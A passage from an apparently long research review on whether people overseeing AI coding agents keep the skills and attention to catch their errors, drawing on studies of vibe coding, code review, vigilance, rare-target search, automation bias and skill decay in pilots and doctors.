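In a second survey, Virk and Liu laid out the AI's steps in a list, and eight of nine people noticed the pricing error. When the list also offered two alternatives for each step, only four of nine did. But on four of the eight tasks, people who saw alternatives found the most flaws, though not the ones the alternatives pointed to. Seeing other options may encourage people to think harder, but many participants could not tell whether an option was better. The groups were small, and the surveys included no data analysts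 for comparison, so they can't show how much technical experience would have helped.

### Judging software by using it

Non-programmers are more likely to judge software correctly when they can see what it does. In "vibe coding", people describe a program in plain language and judge it by running it, usually without reading the code. *Vibe Coding with Google AI Studio Case Study* (2026) describes an educational management student with no programming background who built an app for organizing school trips. She wrote the specification, tested the app and got its bugs fixed, all in Romanian. She knew how school trips work, so she could recognize a wrong result.

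This shows that a person who has never written a program can specify and test a useful one. But it is a single success, and the person had already completed an AI course and built more than 20 smaller projects. Using an app also reveals only some of its faults. A teacher might use the trips app for months without discovering that one family can open another family's records.

Knowledge of computing seems to help people direct an AI's programming even when they can't see the code. Thorgeirsson, Weidmann and Su (2026), in *Computer Science Achievement and Writing Skills Predict Vibe Coding Proficiency*, had 100 students recreate small graphical apps by instructing an AI, without seeing the code. A grader scored the results. Scores correlated at 0.39 with performance on a computer science test and at 0.29 with writing skill. The link with computer science remained after adjusting for general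 cognitive ability. However, a correlation of 0.39 accounts for only about 15% of the variation in scores. The test measured what students knew, which they may have learned from lectures as well as from programming.

People without experience seem to fall behind mainly when something goes wrong. *From Prompting to Verification* (Fawzy, Tahir and Blincoe, 2026) surveyed 162 vibe coders, split equally among non-developers, novices and professionals. The three groups had similar views of the quality of AI-generated code, but less experienced people relied more on asking the AI to try again and reported more trouble understanding the code when errors arose. About 45% of professionals said they always checked the code before using it, and the only people who said they never did were non-developers. *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (2025) cites a case in which a non-professional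 pasted 31 error messages in a row back into the AI. Today's agents fix many such errors without being asked, which leaves people with the faults that produce no error message.

Often the only person who examines an AI agent's change to software is the developer who asked for it. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) found this in 40% of agent-written changes to public software projects. The equivalent figure for human-written changes was 21.5%. In online discussions analyzed in *An Endless Stream of AI Slop* (Baltes, Cheong and Treude, 2026), developers complained about colleagues who could not say what their own submissions did. One described a designer who had built a whole web app with AI, and a freelancer hired to clean it up who deleted more than 90 of its 100 files.

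### Basketball players, coaches and journalists

The surveys compare people who differ in many ways besides whether they have done the work. A basketball experiment comes closer to separating doing from watching. *Action anticipation and motor resonance in elite basketball players* (Aglioti, Cesari and colleagues, 2008) tested ten players from Italy's professional league, ten students who had never played, and ten "expert watchers" (five coaches and five sports journalists). The watchers saw about eight hours of basketball a week, and the players trained for about seven.

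All participants watched 120 clips of free throws, half of which went in. Each clip stopped at one of ten points, from 0.43 seconds after the start, when the shooter was still moving, to 1.62 seconds, when the ball was about to reach the basket. The ball left the shooter's hand at 0.78 seconds. After each clip, they answered "in", "out" or "I don't know". The last two columns of the table are calculated from the published averages.

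| Group | Correct | Wrong | Don't know | Correct when they gave a prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Players | 66.7% | 3.8% | 29.5% | 95% |
| Coaches and journalists | 43.8% | 16.9% | 39.3% | 72% |
| Novices | 40.4% | 10.2% | 49.4% | 80% |

Players were significantly more accurate than the watchers and the novices, who did not differ significantly. The gap was widest before the ball left the hand, which suggests that players were reading the shooter's body. Players gave more correct answers than "don't know" answers from 0.57 seconds on, the watchers from 0.71 and the novices from 0.78, when they could see the ball's flight. The watchers were as willing as the players to predict early, but they were wrong far more often.

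The watchers had seen thousands of shots and found out each time whether the ball went in, so a lack of feedback can't explain their results. If watching counts as a kind of supervising, ρ was very low for this skill. However, players have to predict shots to get into position for the rebound, while watchers have little reason to predict them.

Aglioti and colleagues write that the watchers had no direct experience of playing, but they also report that the coaches among them had stopped playing an average of 9.4 years earlier. The watchers would have averaged about 54% correct if the coaches had predicted as well as the players and the journalists only as well as the novices. They averaged 44%, which is weak evidence that having once played is not enough. But there were only five coaches, they may never have played professionally, and the watchers were on average nine years older than the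 players.

A later experiment did not find the same early advantage. Li and Feng (2020), in *The effects of sport expertise and shot results*, showed free throws to 30 college players, 28 recreational players and 30 non-athletes, and required everyone to answer "in" or "out" every time. The college players did better than the non-athletes only when the ball was already falling toward the basket. At that point, the college players were right 71% of the time and the non-athletes 59%.

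The college players were no better than non-athletes at recognizing missed shots, which are the closest equivalent to the errors a reviewer looks for. They correctly identified 42% of misses, compared with 48% for non-athletes, a difference that chance could explain. They also mistook 31% of successful shots for misses, compared with 40% for non-athletes. Under the signal detection formulas, both groups had low sensitivity, at 0.29 for players and 0.20 for non-athletes. The players had a higher threshold for calling a miss (0.35 compared with 0.15), so much of their apparent skill at recognizing successful shots was a tendency to answer "in". *The Effect of Judgement Bias on Cue Utilization for Shot Prediction* (2021) cites other studies in which players had an advantage only on successful shots. However, Li and Feng's players were not professionals, and they saw six still pictures a second,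 which may have hidden subtle movements.

A motor skill is only a limited stand-in for intellectual work. Aglioti and colleagues also stimulated people's brains with magnetic pulses and measured the response in their hand muscles. The response differed between misses and successful shots only in players, and only when the clip ended as the ball left the shooter's hand. At that moment, the angle of the shooter's little finger was the only visible difference between the two. *Action anticipation beyond the action observation network* (Abreu, Macaluso and colleagues, 2012), a brain-imaging study, linked experts' correct predictions to a region involved in body awareness. Code review has no such link to the body. A reviewer can also reread a line, run the program or look something up, while a viewer has less than a second. Aglioti and colleagues' experiment shows that long exposure to a kind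 of work can fail to teach people to judge it, but it is little guide to how large the gap would be in programming.

### Reading code and writing code

Research on beginners offers more direct evidence about programming. Teachers distinguish three skills: tracing code, which means working out by hand what each line does to the data; explaining what a piece of code is for; and writing code. Reviewers need the first two. They trace when they follow a refund through the billing service, and they explain when they realize that a function was meant to prevent double refunds.

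An influential 2008 study by Lopez and colleagues suggested that students learn to trace and explain code before they can write it. Among its 38 students, skill at tracing loops accounted for 15% of the differences in writing scores and skill at explaining code for 7%, but together they accounted for 46%. This is odd because two skills that usually go together should jointly account for less than the sum of their separate shares, which is 22%. With so few students, the combined figure may be a fluke.

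*Reevaluating the relationship between explaining, tracing, and writing skills in CS1* (Fowler, Smith and colleagues, 2022) repeated the analysis with more than 600 students and four exams. It compared every plausible arrangement of the skills, including ones in which writing predicts reading. Different arrangements fit best on each exam, and a simplified version of the 2008 order ranked between 9th and 125th out of 151. The skills were so strongly correlated that the exams could not show which came first.

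People who write code well usually read it well too, but this does not mean that people must write code to learn to read it. In a study that Fowler and colleagues describe, students who practiced only tracing did better on a writing test, especially in using correct syntax, so some skill evidently carries over from reading to writing. Oversight depends more on whether people who rarely write code can still learn to read it well. To find out, a course could randomly assign some students to practice reading and tracing code and others to practice writing it, then test everyone on finding faults in unfamiliar programs.

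### Who finds defects

More experienced programmers are generally better at finding and fixing faults. In the Python experiment with seeded errors, programmers who rated themselves advanced fixed more than three times the share of errors that beginners did. In *Show Me Why It's Correct* (2025), which tested a tool for comparing possible bug fixes, students with more than five years of programming did about 36% better than those with two to five years, with or without the tool.

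Experience in a particular language may matter separately from general programming experience. In *Do AI models help produce verified bug fixes?* (2025), programmers fixed bugs in programs written in Eiffel, a less common language. Novices solved more problems with AI, while experienced programmers solved more without it. But people with long experience of Eiffel seemed to benefit most from AI, perhaps because they could recognize bad suggestions. The results varied so widely that this is only a conjecture. If it is right, a veteran Java programmer who has never written Go would be a weaker reviewer of the billing service than their years of experience suggest.

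Being a programmer is far from enough, though. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026) asked 86 Python programmers to judge AI-written assertions, which are one-line checks that stop a program if its result breaks a rule. Some researchers have proposed that people review such checks instead of the code because the checks are much shorter. One assertion checked a function that reports whether any two numbers in a list are closer together than a given threshold. The assertion was meant to avoid comparing a number with itself, but it skipped every pair of equal numbers, so it would reject the right answer if the list contained 3 twice.

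Participants judged 74% of correct assertions and 49% of faulty ones accurately, with about the same confidence, which gives a signal detection sensitivity of about 0.62. A coin flip would have caught about as many faulty assertions, but it would have wrongly flagged half of the correct ones instead of 26%. Ten programmers who thought aloud during the task often compared the assertion with the function's description phrase by phrase. That method can miss logical errors in an assertion whose wording matches the description. Plain English explanations did not help overall, and poor ones made people more confident. Short formal statements are therefore not always easy to review, which weakens the hope that overseers could simply read what a proof checker proves.

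People seem to judge work better when they are given a concrete case. *LLM-Based Test-Driven Interactive Code Generation* (2024) describes an assistant that asks the user whether a particular test matches what they want, then discards the programs that are inconsistent with the answer. Participants judged the AI's code correctly 84% of the time with one version of this assistant, compared with 40% with an assistant that lacked this feature. Someone who has never programmed could answer such a question, for example whether the balance should be zero after a customer pays $50 and gets $50 back. But a wrong answer makes the assistant discard every correct program, and somebody or something still has to think of the case.

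A reviewer also needs to know what the author was trying to do. Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026), in *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, tracked the eye movements of 32 software practitioners as they reviewed code. The researchers falsely labeled some of the code as AI-generated and showed it with an invented prompt. Fourteen participants used the prompt, either as a requirement to check the code against or as background. The experiment did not measure whether this helped them find faults.

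*The End of Code Review* (2026) argues from the record of human reviewers that coding agents should replace them. It cites research at Microsoft which concluded that code reviews seldom catch deep errors in logic and are more useful for spreading knowledge and keeping code maintainable. Those reviewers wrote code for a living, and that did not make them good at finding bugs in ordinary review. But they may have found few deep errors because whoever wrote the code had already removed most of them, or because the reviewers spent little time looking. The record is a good reason not to idealize the reviewers whose skills agents may erode, but it doesn't show that people who had never written code would review it equally well.

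### Critics, coaches and expert leaders

Many people whose judgment of a kind of work is respected no longer do that work, and some never did. A book editor can tell that a chapter drags without being able to write a novel. Arrigo Sacchi never played professional soccer but coached AC Milan to two European Cups.

These examples show that people can sometimes judge work they cannot do themselves. But people remember Sacchi because he was exceptional, and there is no similar record of coaches who failed because they had never played. Editors also have an advantage over code reviewers. A dull chapter bores an editor as it would any reader, but someone can use a program without noticing that it lacks a refund check. To explain why the chapter drags, the editor needs to know more about how stories work, but does not necessarily need to have written one.

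*Gymnastic Judges Benefit From Their Own Motor Experience as Gymnasts* (Pizzera, 2012) more directly tests people whose job is to judge. In the study, 58 judges rated videos of 31 gymnasts performing a skill on the balance beam. Judges who could perform the skill themselves rated it more accurately than those who could not, even though all of them had formal training and practice at judging. As in basketball, however, the skill was physical, and people who had learned it may have differed in other ways.

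Research on leadership mostly favors people who know the core work. Amanda Goodall's *Physician-Leaders and Hospital Performance* (2011) found that among leading US hospitals, those run by doctors had higher quality rankings than those run by professional managers, though this may be because strong hospitals prefer doctors as leaders. Goodall's *Highly Cited Leaders and the Performance of Research Universities* (2009) followed universities over time and found that research quality improved on average after they appointed an accomplished scholar as leader. With Lawrence Kahn and Andrew Oswald, Goodall also found that outstanding players tended to win more games later as professional basketball coaches.

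This evidence is about people who used to do the work. The coaches had retired as players, and the head of a hospital or university has little time for patients or research. Their success suggests that some of what people learn by doing the work stays useful long after they stop. This is consistent with the coaches' poor predictions in the free-throw experiment, because a coach's job is to choose players and plan games. But leadership also depends on attracting good staff and earning their respect, so an organization's results are weak evidence of how well its leader spots faulty work.

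### Which parts of oversight depend on execution

The experience someone needs therefore depends on the part of the job. In the table, "past" execution means having done the work at some time, and "recent" means still doing it regularly.

| Part of oversight | Execution it seems to need | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Saying what the result should be | Neither, if the person knows the field | School-trips app; students who never saw the code |
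| Checking visible behavior or running complete tests | Neither | School-trips app; judging concrete test cases |
| Noticing what a design leaves out | Past, or equivalent knowledge | Mostly inference; supported by missed omissions in sales analyses |
| Finding hidden faults in code | Past, probably in the same language | Experience predicts success, but even programmers miss many faults |
| Diagnosing a fault | Past, and probably some recent | Debugging gap in the Trio experiment; pilots' trouble with faulty instruments |
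| Taking over quickly | Recent | Pilots' precision at the controls |

The entries for past execution are the easiest to dispute. A reviewer needs to know how such work goes wrong and how else it could have been done. People usually learn this by doing the work, but they might also learn it by studying hundreds of past failures. None of the evidence, including the students' results, rules this out.

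The evidence on recency in programming is weaker still. Years of experience don't show whether an engineer wrote code last week or stopped two years ago, and pilots' skills may fade differently from programmers'. A software company could test whether recent practice matters by comparing its engineering managers who coded for a decade and then stopped with equally experienced colleagues who still code. Both groups would review the same set of changes, some with seeded errors, to see how well they tell flawed changes from sound ones. If the managers did as well, engineers who now direct agents would have less reason to fear losing their judgment, although newcomers who had never written code would still lack that experience.

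## Why skilled reviewers miss errors when the machine is usually right

A reviewer with recent practice can still miss a bug. An engineer who writes Go every day might be able to find the missing refund within minutes, yet approve the change without looking because the agent's last 50 changes were fine.

Before their Python experiment, Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed 12 regular AI users about times they had accepted its output without checking it carefully. One had checked a system's work at first, then relaxed: "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." Another knew this was happening and called it a lack of discipline. A third noticed the lapse only when an AI cited an article that did not exist. In the experiment, participants often missed the hidden errors but readily spotted faulty code when a check visibly failed.

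### Attention and complacency

The half-hour limit on attention that Bainbridge cited comes from research by the British psychologist Norman Mackworth. In an experiment he described in a 1948 paper, people watched a pointer tick around a blank dial for two hours and pressed a key whenever it jumped twice as far as usual. They missed about 16% of the double jumps in the first half hour and more than a quarter after that. Lost skill cannot explain the decline, because people don't forget how to see a double jump in half an hour.

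Code reviewers are also busy, and being busy causes complacency, which means checking an automated system too little. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviewed the research and found that complacency arises when other tasks compete for a person's attention. In a 1993 experiment by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, people steered and managed fuel by hand in a simple flight simulation while an automated system watched the engines. When the system's reliability stayed constant, they caught about a third of the engine faults it missed. When its reliability kept changing, they caught about four-fifths. People who had nothing to do but monitor the engines caught nearly all of them.

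Automation bias can cause errors of omission, as when an engineer approves the refund change because an AI reviewer flagged nothing, and errors of commission, as when an engineer rewrites sound code because the AI reviewer wrongly flagged it. Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that complacency and automation bias overlap and that both affect experts as well as novices. They also concluded that simple practice does not cure complacency and that training and instructions do not prevent automation bias. If they are right, having engineers write more code by hand would not be enough to make them check more.

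Checking less can also be sensible. The psychologist Neville Moray objected that people are complacent only if they check less often than is justified by how often the machine fails and how serious a failure would be. By that standard, a missed fault does not prove complacency, because even someone who follows the best checking schedule will miss some faults.

### Rare targets

In 2005, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner used a laboratory version of airport baggage screening to test how a target's rarity affects people's ability to find it. Participants missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, 16% when a tenth did, and 30% when one in a hundred did (reported in Kunar, 2022, *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*).

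Kunar describes two likely reasons people miss rare targets. They stop searching sooner, and they need more evidence before they report a target. Eye-tracking supports the first reason, since people searching for rare targets make fewer eye movements and more often never look at the target. Habitual presses of the "no target" key, which some researchers suspected were the cause, don't fully explain the misses. People still missed rare targets more often after researchers removed those slips from the data.

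Mind wandering may explain much of the effect. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, had 60 people look for a T among Ls in 1,420 displays. The T appeared in 10% of displays for some people and 50% for others. After a quarter of the displays, participants said whether they had been thinking about the task. In most of the analyses, target frequency explained little more once the researchers accounted for mind wandering. They still think rarity has some direct effect. Finding a T is also much easier than finding a missing refund, so the balance of causes could differ in code review.

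Experts miss rare targets too. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal work of 14 radiologists over nine months. About 1% of the mammograms they read in that period showed cancer. The radiologists missed 30% of the added cancers. Six of them later read all 100 cases in a laboratory, where half the cases had cancer, and missed 12%. In the laboratory, at least one of the six found each of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic, and all six found seven of them.

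The radiologists also raised false alarms on fewer healthy cases in the clinic (20%) than in the laboratory (27%). The signal detection formulas give a higher threshold in the clinic (0.16) than in the laboratory (−0.28). Sensitivity was 1.37 in the clinic and 1.79 in the laboratory, but with so few cases, chance could explain the difference. Besides cancer being more common in the laboratory, the radiologists there knew they were in a study and no patient depended on them. Whatever the reason, they missed cancers in the clinic that they had the skill to find.

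The effect also appears in airport screeners and drivers, according to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, and it has proved hard to reduce.

One kind of error can be rare even when errors overall are not. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes data from a game where players screen luggage for 78 illegal items. Players spotted 92% of items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. A reviewer who regularly finds crashes and ignored errors in an agent's code may therefore still miss an unusual fault, such as a refund that goes to the wrong customer.

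### Fewer missed errors, but a larger share

Suppose Wolfe's miss rates applied to a person reviewing 1,000 items from an agent. Those rates come from brief searches of pictures, so they illustrate the pattern but do not predict how many bugs an engineer would miss.

| Agent's error rate | Errors in 1,000 items | Share missed | Errors missed | Errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 500 | 7% | 35 | 465 |
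| 10% | 100 | 16% | 16 | 84 |
| 1% | 10 | 30% | 3 | 7 |

When the agent's error rate falls from 10% to 1%, the reviewer misses almost twice the share of errors, but the number that get through drops from 16 to 3. If every error does the same harm, customers are much better off. If the reviewer stayed as alert as before, only 1.6 errors would get through on average.

The number of missed errors matters most to customers, while the share missed shows how much protection the reviewer provides. A firm needs both to decide whether review is worth its cost. At 10 minutes an item, reviewing 1,000 items takes about 167 hours. The reviewer catches one error for every two hours of work with the worse agent, and one for about every 24 hours with the better one. At $100 an hour, the cost of catching an error rises from about $200 to about $2,400. The firm could reasonably stop reviewing changes whose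 errors cost $500 each, but it should keep reviewing those whose errors cost $50,000.

The fall from 16 to 3 is much less reassuring if a single missed error would be ruinous, for example because it would expose every customer's bank details. With the better agent, each item has a 0.3% chance of containing an error that the reviewer misses. The chance that at least one gets through in 1,000 items is

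1 − 0.997^1000 ≈ 95%

The chance was practically 100% with the worse agent, so making the agent ten times as reliable barely reduced the danger. To bring the chance below 1%, the reviewer would have to miss no more than about one error in 1,000. No human reviewer is likely to manage that, so the firm needs protection that doesn't depend on someone noticing the error, such as denying the agent access to the bank details.

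Between these extremes, the better agent causes more total harm than the worse one if its average missed error does more than 5.3 times as much harm (16 divided by 3). That could happen if a firm responds to the agent's reliability by giving it riskier work. Giving it more work can have a similar effect. If the team now accepts 10,000 items instead of 1,000, the reviewer misses 30 of the better agent's errors, almost twice the 16 missed with the worse agent.

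### Following a wrong answer

In a 2023 experiment, Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave tasks to 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group, some of whom could use GPT-4. About half worked on a business case designed so that GPT-4 would tend to get it wrong. The right answer depended on details in interview notes, although the accompanying spreadsheets seemed to contain everything necessary. About 84% of the consultants without AI solved the case, and those with AI were 19 percentage points less likely to solve it.

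The consultants received AI access at random, so both groups were probably about equally able. At least 19 of every 100 who used AI would therefore have got the answer right without it. AI users who had received a short introduction to using GPT-4 did worse than those who had not.

GPT-4 was an early system, and today's models might well solve the case. But people who use newer models have the same difficulty with the problems those models still get wrong, and those problems may be harder to recognize. In the other half of the experiment, on tasks that suited GPT-4, consultants who used it worked faster and produced better results. When AI succeeds like this, people have good reason to rely on it, so they get little practice at noticing when they shouldn't.

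Confidence in AI may affect how carefully people think. Margondai and colleagues cite a survey by Lee and colleagues (2025) in which 319 knowledge workers described 936 real uses of generative AI. Those with more confidence in the AI reported less critical thinking. However, the survey can't show that confidence caused people to think less critically. They may have been confident because the AI was good at the task, in which case less scrutiny may have been justified. The survey also relied on people's ratings of their own thinking rather than testing it.

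The most comprehensive evidence on people working with AI is Vaccaro and colleagues' 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI. The combination tended to beat both when people were better than the AI at the task, and to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better, presumably because people overruled correct answers or failed to recognize wrong ones.

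If an agent becomes much more accurate than its reviewer, giving the reviewer the final say could lower the quality of the result. But Margondai and colleagues point out that most of the experiments used simple systems from before today's language models, and that the results varied enormously. About 98% of the variation came from real differences between experiments rather than chance, so the average is a poor guide to how any particular team will perform. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) cites newer studies in which agents that browse the web and use computers did better working with a person than alone.

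### How much people have to review

Agents also create more work to review. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the term "oversight saturation" for agents producing more than people can properly check. Repeated requests for approval wear people down until they approve by reflex. This can go on for a long time before a serious failure reveals it.

Some developers already describe something similar in the 2025 online discussions that Baltes and colleagues analyzed. One team reported 30 proposed changes a day for six reviewers, or five each. Some reviewers refused to look at any change longer than 500 lines. These anecdotes come from people annoyed enough to post, so they do not show how common the problem is.

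Reviewers seem to find fewer defects when they hurry. In 2006, the software company SmartBear published an analysis of about 2,500 code reviews at Cisco. When reviewers read more than 450 lines an hour, they found fewer defects per line than average in 87% of cases. Some of the code read quickly may have been simple and had few defects to find, and SmartBear sells review tools. At 450 lines an hour, a reviewer would need almost four and a half hours a day to read five changes, each as long as the 400-line refund change. With 20 such changes and the same amount of time, the reviewer would have about 13 minutes for each and would have to read four times as fast.

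Agarwal and colleagues found that in mid-2025, more than half of the agent-written changes that public software projects accepted had received no human review. By early 2026, this had fallen to about 14%, the same as for human-written changes. But projects accepted agent-written changes several times faster than human-written ones, with less discussion per line. Agarwal and colleagues also cite a study by Yu and colleagues, which found that individual reviewers approved more agent-written changes over time and commented on fewer. These trends could both be true if more changes now get reviewed, but less thoroughly. None of these figures measures how long reviewers spent reading.

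One proposed solution is to supervise agents while they work. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people cannot reliably catch agents' errors by reviewing only the output. An engineer watching an agent might stop a bad database migration before it finished. But the engineer would spend hours watching a process that almost always goes well, much as Mackworth's participants did.

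### Telling inattention from deskilling

A reviewer who misses many errors may have lost the skill to find them or may not be looking closely. Signal detection measures don't always separate these two explanations. Suppose the engineer who once flagged 80% of faulty changes and 10% of sound ones (a sensitivity of 2.12) now reads only half the changes and approves the rest. The engineer then flags 40% of faulty changes and 5% of sound ones, and measured sensitivity drops to 1.39, although the engineer hasn't lost any skill.

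A better test would have the same people review similar changes under two conditions. In the routine condition, researchers would plant a few errors in ordinary work without telling the reviewers. In the alerted condition, reviewers would know that about half the changes were faulty and would have plenty of time. The table shows invented results for four reviewers.

| Reviewer | Errors caught in routine work | Errors caught when alerted |
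|---|---|---|
| Skilled and attentive | 75% | 80% |
| Skilled but inattentive | 40% | 80% |
| Deskilled but attentive | 45% | 50% |
| Deskilled and inattentive | 25% | 50% |

The second and third reviewers perform nearly the same in routine review but differently when alerted to possible faults. Researchers would also have to count false alarms, because people who expect faults flag more work that is sound. To show deskilling, they would need an earlier score, because someone who scores low when alerted may never have had the skill.

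Logs can also show whether a reviewer opened the relevant file or ran a relevant test, though someone who didn't may not have known where to look. A reviewer who starts finding errors again an hour after a visible failure probably had the skill all along, since a deskilled reviewer would likely need days or weeks of practice.

Firms need to know whether their engineers have lost skill or stopped paying attention, because the remedies differ. A month of writing Go by hand could restore a deskilled engineer's ability to diagnose a wrong balance, but it would do little for one who approves changes without reading them. Reminders and a smaller workload could help that second engineer, but someone who no longer understands the code will not find the bug just by looking longer.

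Laboratory studies suggest that changing how people search can help even without training in the task. *Eliminating the Low-Prevalence Effect in Visual Search With a Remarkably Simple Strategy* reports that people missed far fewer rare targets when they had to pick out whatever looked most like a target in every display. A code reviewer could similarly name the riskiest part of each change before approving it, though nobody seems to have tested this.

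The timing of the machine's opinion matters too. In one of Kunar's experiments, people with no training in radiology missed fewer cancers and raised no more false alarms when they searched each mammogram before seeing the computer's marks than when the marks appeared from the start. In another experiment, people could choose whether to see the marks after searching, and they chose to see them only 34% of the time. An engineer could likewise read the code before the agent's summary, but the review tool may need to hide the summary at first.

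Making reviewers more alert can also lead them to flag correct work. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes experiments in which Wolfe and colleagues tried several ways to help people find rare targets. The only one that worked was showing people short bursts of frequent targets with feedback, and it also increased false alarms. More false alarms may be acceptable when a missed error could expose customers' bank details, but not when the worst outcome is a misaligned button.

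Inattention may also erode skill, because an engineer who approves changes without reading them gets almost no practice at diagnosis. In the first month, feedback on missed errors might be enough to restore the engineer's performance, but after several years the engineer might miss bugs even when paying close attention.

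## How oversight skill can be kept up, and at what cost

People can keep up oversight skill by doing some of the work themselves, by training on simulated failures, or by changing how they review. All of these take time away from directing agents. How much time depends on how fast the skill fades without practice.

### How fast unused skills fade

In 1998 the psychologist Winfred Arthur and colleagues pooled results from 53 articles and found that people lost more skill the longer they went without using it. Skill at mental tasks declined more than skill at physical ones, and accuracy declined more than speed.

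A much larger review, *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), pooled 457 reports. Without practice, people lost half of their accuracy gains from training in about 6.5 months and half of their speed gains in about 13 months. Someone returning to a skill may therefore work nearly as fast as before but make more mistakes.

That review covers only skills with a physical component, such as stitching a wound, and not skills like spotting a missing refund. An earlier version of the analysis, *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Procedural Skill Retention and Decay* (Tatel, 2023), left out tests answered by speaking or ticking a box. *Factors Influencing Knowledge and Skill Decay in Organizational Training*, which also covers knowledge, found that performance faded more on tasks with greater cognitive demands. The airline pilots who could hold an altitude but lost track of the route fit this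 pattern. An engineer's ability to diagnose faults probably fades at least as fast as their typing.

Some skills fade much faster than others. According to *Evidence for recency of practice standards for regulated health practitioners in Australia*, skill at managing a patient's airway in an emergency declines four to six months after training, and skill at keyhole surgery after six to eight months. Skill at inserting dialysis catheters lasts more than a year. *Surgery and technical skill decay* reports loss of keyhole surgery skill as early as 11 weeks, among medical students doing difficult tasks such as tying knots.

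Much less is known about how quickly experienced people lose skill. Most of these studies tested novices or recent graduates, and *Procedural Skills Decay in Emergency Medicine* found little data on fully qualified physicians. Losing half of a skill in 6.5 months corresponds to a fading rate of about 1.3 a year in the skill equation, more than six times the 0.2 used in the earlier examples. An engineer with ten years of Go who still reads it every day should lose skill far more slowly than a student who took one course and stopped, but how much more slowly is unknown.

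Refresher practice can restore some skills quickly. Schildt, Pohjola and colleagues (2026), in *Microsurgical skill decay in novices one year after training*, retested 25 medical students who had taken an eight-hour course in stitching under magnification. After a year with almost no practice, the students had kept 76% of their gain in speed, 68% of their reduction in errors and 60% of their gain in quality, which a surgeon rated from video. When they repeated the task after resting for about five minutes, their speed returned to its level just after the course, but the quality of their stitching did not.

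An attempt of about half an hour restored the speed that had taken eight hours to learn. Some of the recovery was probably warming up, because the students had made six practice stitches before the earlier tests and none before this one. The result still contradicts the skill equation, in which former experts have almost no head start when they relearn. It also suggests a short refresher may not be enough for a reviewer, who needs accuracy more than speed.

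### Regular work without AI

The most direct way to maintain oversight skill is to keep doing some of the work by hand. The US aviation regulator's *Flightpath Management* (FAA, 2022) advises airlines to encourage pilots to fly manually on ordinary flights, occasionally for a whole departure or arrival. The captain decides when this is safe, based on the weather, traffic and crew fatigue. The guidance also advises pilots to vary which systems they switch off. Flying without the moving map or the flight director makes them do the mental work as well as move the controls.

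The FAA advises against quotas, such as 10 hours of manual flying a month, unless scientific evidence supports them. That is reasonable, since the studies of pilots link recent practice to better flying but don't show how much is enough. But the guidance isn't binding, and without a quota a busy pilot can easily end up doing no manual flying.

In hospitals, having doctors work without AI to keep up their skills can harm patients. At the detection rates in the pooled colonoscopy trials, 100 unaided examinations would find adenomas in eight fewer patients than 100 with AI. A hospital could avoid most of this harm by hiding the software's marks until the doctor has searched a stretch of bowel. The doctor would practice searching and get immediate feedback, and the patient would still benefit from the software. Examinations would take longer, though, and nobody seems to have tested whether this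 method preserves skill.

The evidence on alternating between assisted and unaided work is mixed. Unaided detection fell at the Polish centers but not at the Japanese hospital.

Classrooms carry no such risk to patients. Rohini Ganjoo of George Washington University sometimes has students solve problems with their laptops closed, according to *Could using AI erode a doctor's ability to think?*, an article from the Association of American Medical Colleges. The article does not report whether this improves their skill.

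Software teams can practice coding by hand more safely than hospitals can practice without AI, because a handwritten change to refund code can go through the same tests and review as an agent's. One engineer in Anthropic's 2025 survey sometimes solved problems without Claude to maintain their skills, even when Claude could have solved them. No published trial appears to have tested whether this kind of practice preserves programmers' skills.

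The kind of work people practice probably matters as much as the hours they spend on it. Finding out why a balance is wrong trains the diagnostic skill a reviewer needs far more than typing familiar code does. If the team adopts a new library, writing something small with it by hand would also help people learn skills they might otherwise never acquire.

Deadlines are the obvious threat to practicing without AI. People may also use it when they aren't supposed to, as some did in Shen and Tamkin's pilot studies.

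### Simulators and regular checks

Ordinary flights give pilots too little practice with rare failures, so airlines use simulators. US airlines must train pilots to fly by hand without reliable airspeed readings, the situation that confused the crew of Air France 447.

Federal rules also require pilots to have practiced and been tested recently. eCFR's *§ 121.439 Pilot qualification* requires an airline pilot to have made at least three takeoffs and landings in the past 90 days, in the type of aircraft to be flown or an approved simulator. A pilot who falls short must make three more under the supervision of a check pilot, including a takeoff with a simulated engine failure. LegalFix's *§ 121.441* requires captains to pass a proficiency check every 12 months, and to have passed either a check or a simulator course in the past six months. For charter and commuter flights on instruments, eCFR's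 *§ 135.297 Pilot in command* requires captains to pass an instrument check every six months.

These minimums don't maintain every skill. The long-haul pilots whom Haslbeck and colleagues tested landed often enough to meet the US requirement easily, but they flew much less precisely than the short-haul pilots.

Checks can also become predictable. The FAA warns that pilots know many of the hand-flown exercises so well that the exercises may not reveal their underlying skill. It suggests adding surprises, such as a visual approach flown by hand from 20 miles out without the flight director, automatic thrust or help from air traffic control. Leonidov adds that checks usually include only brief stretches of manual flying, in scenarios that mainly test how pilots manage the automation.

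To decide how often pilots should practice, Leonidov uses a simple formula for skill after t months without practice:

R(t) = R(0) · e^(−λt)

Here R(0) is the starting level and λ is the rate of forgetting. Leonidov assumes that the mental side of manual flying declines by about 30% in four months, which makes λ about 0.09 a month. At that rate, skill falls in about 2.5 months to 80% of its starting level, the lowest Leonidov considers acceptable. After a year it would fall to about 34%, so an annual check would come far too late.

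The formula is useful, but the 30% figure is unsupported. Leonidov takes it from the Boeing 747 experiment, which tested the pilots only once and so could not measure a decline over four months. A software firm could estimate its own λ by testing engineers before and after long periods of leave.

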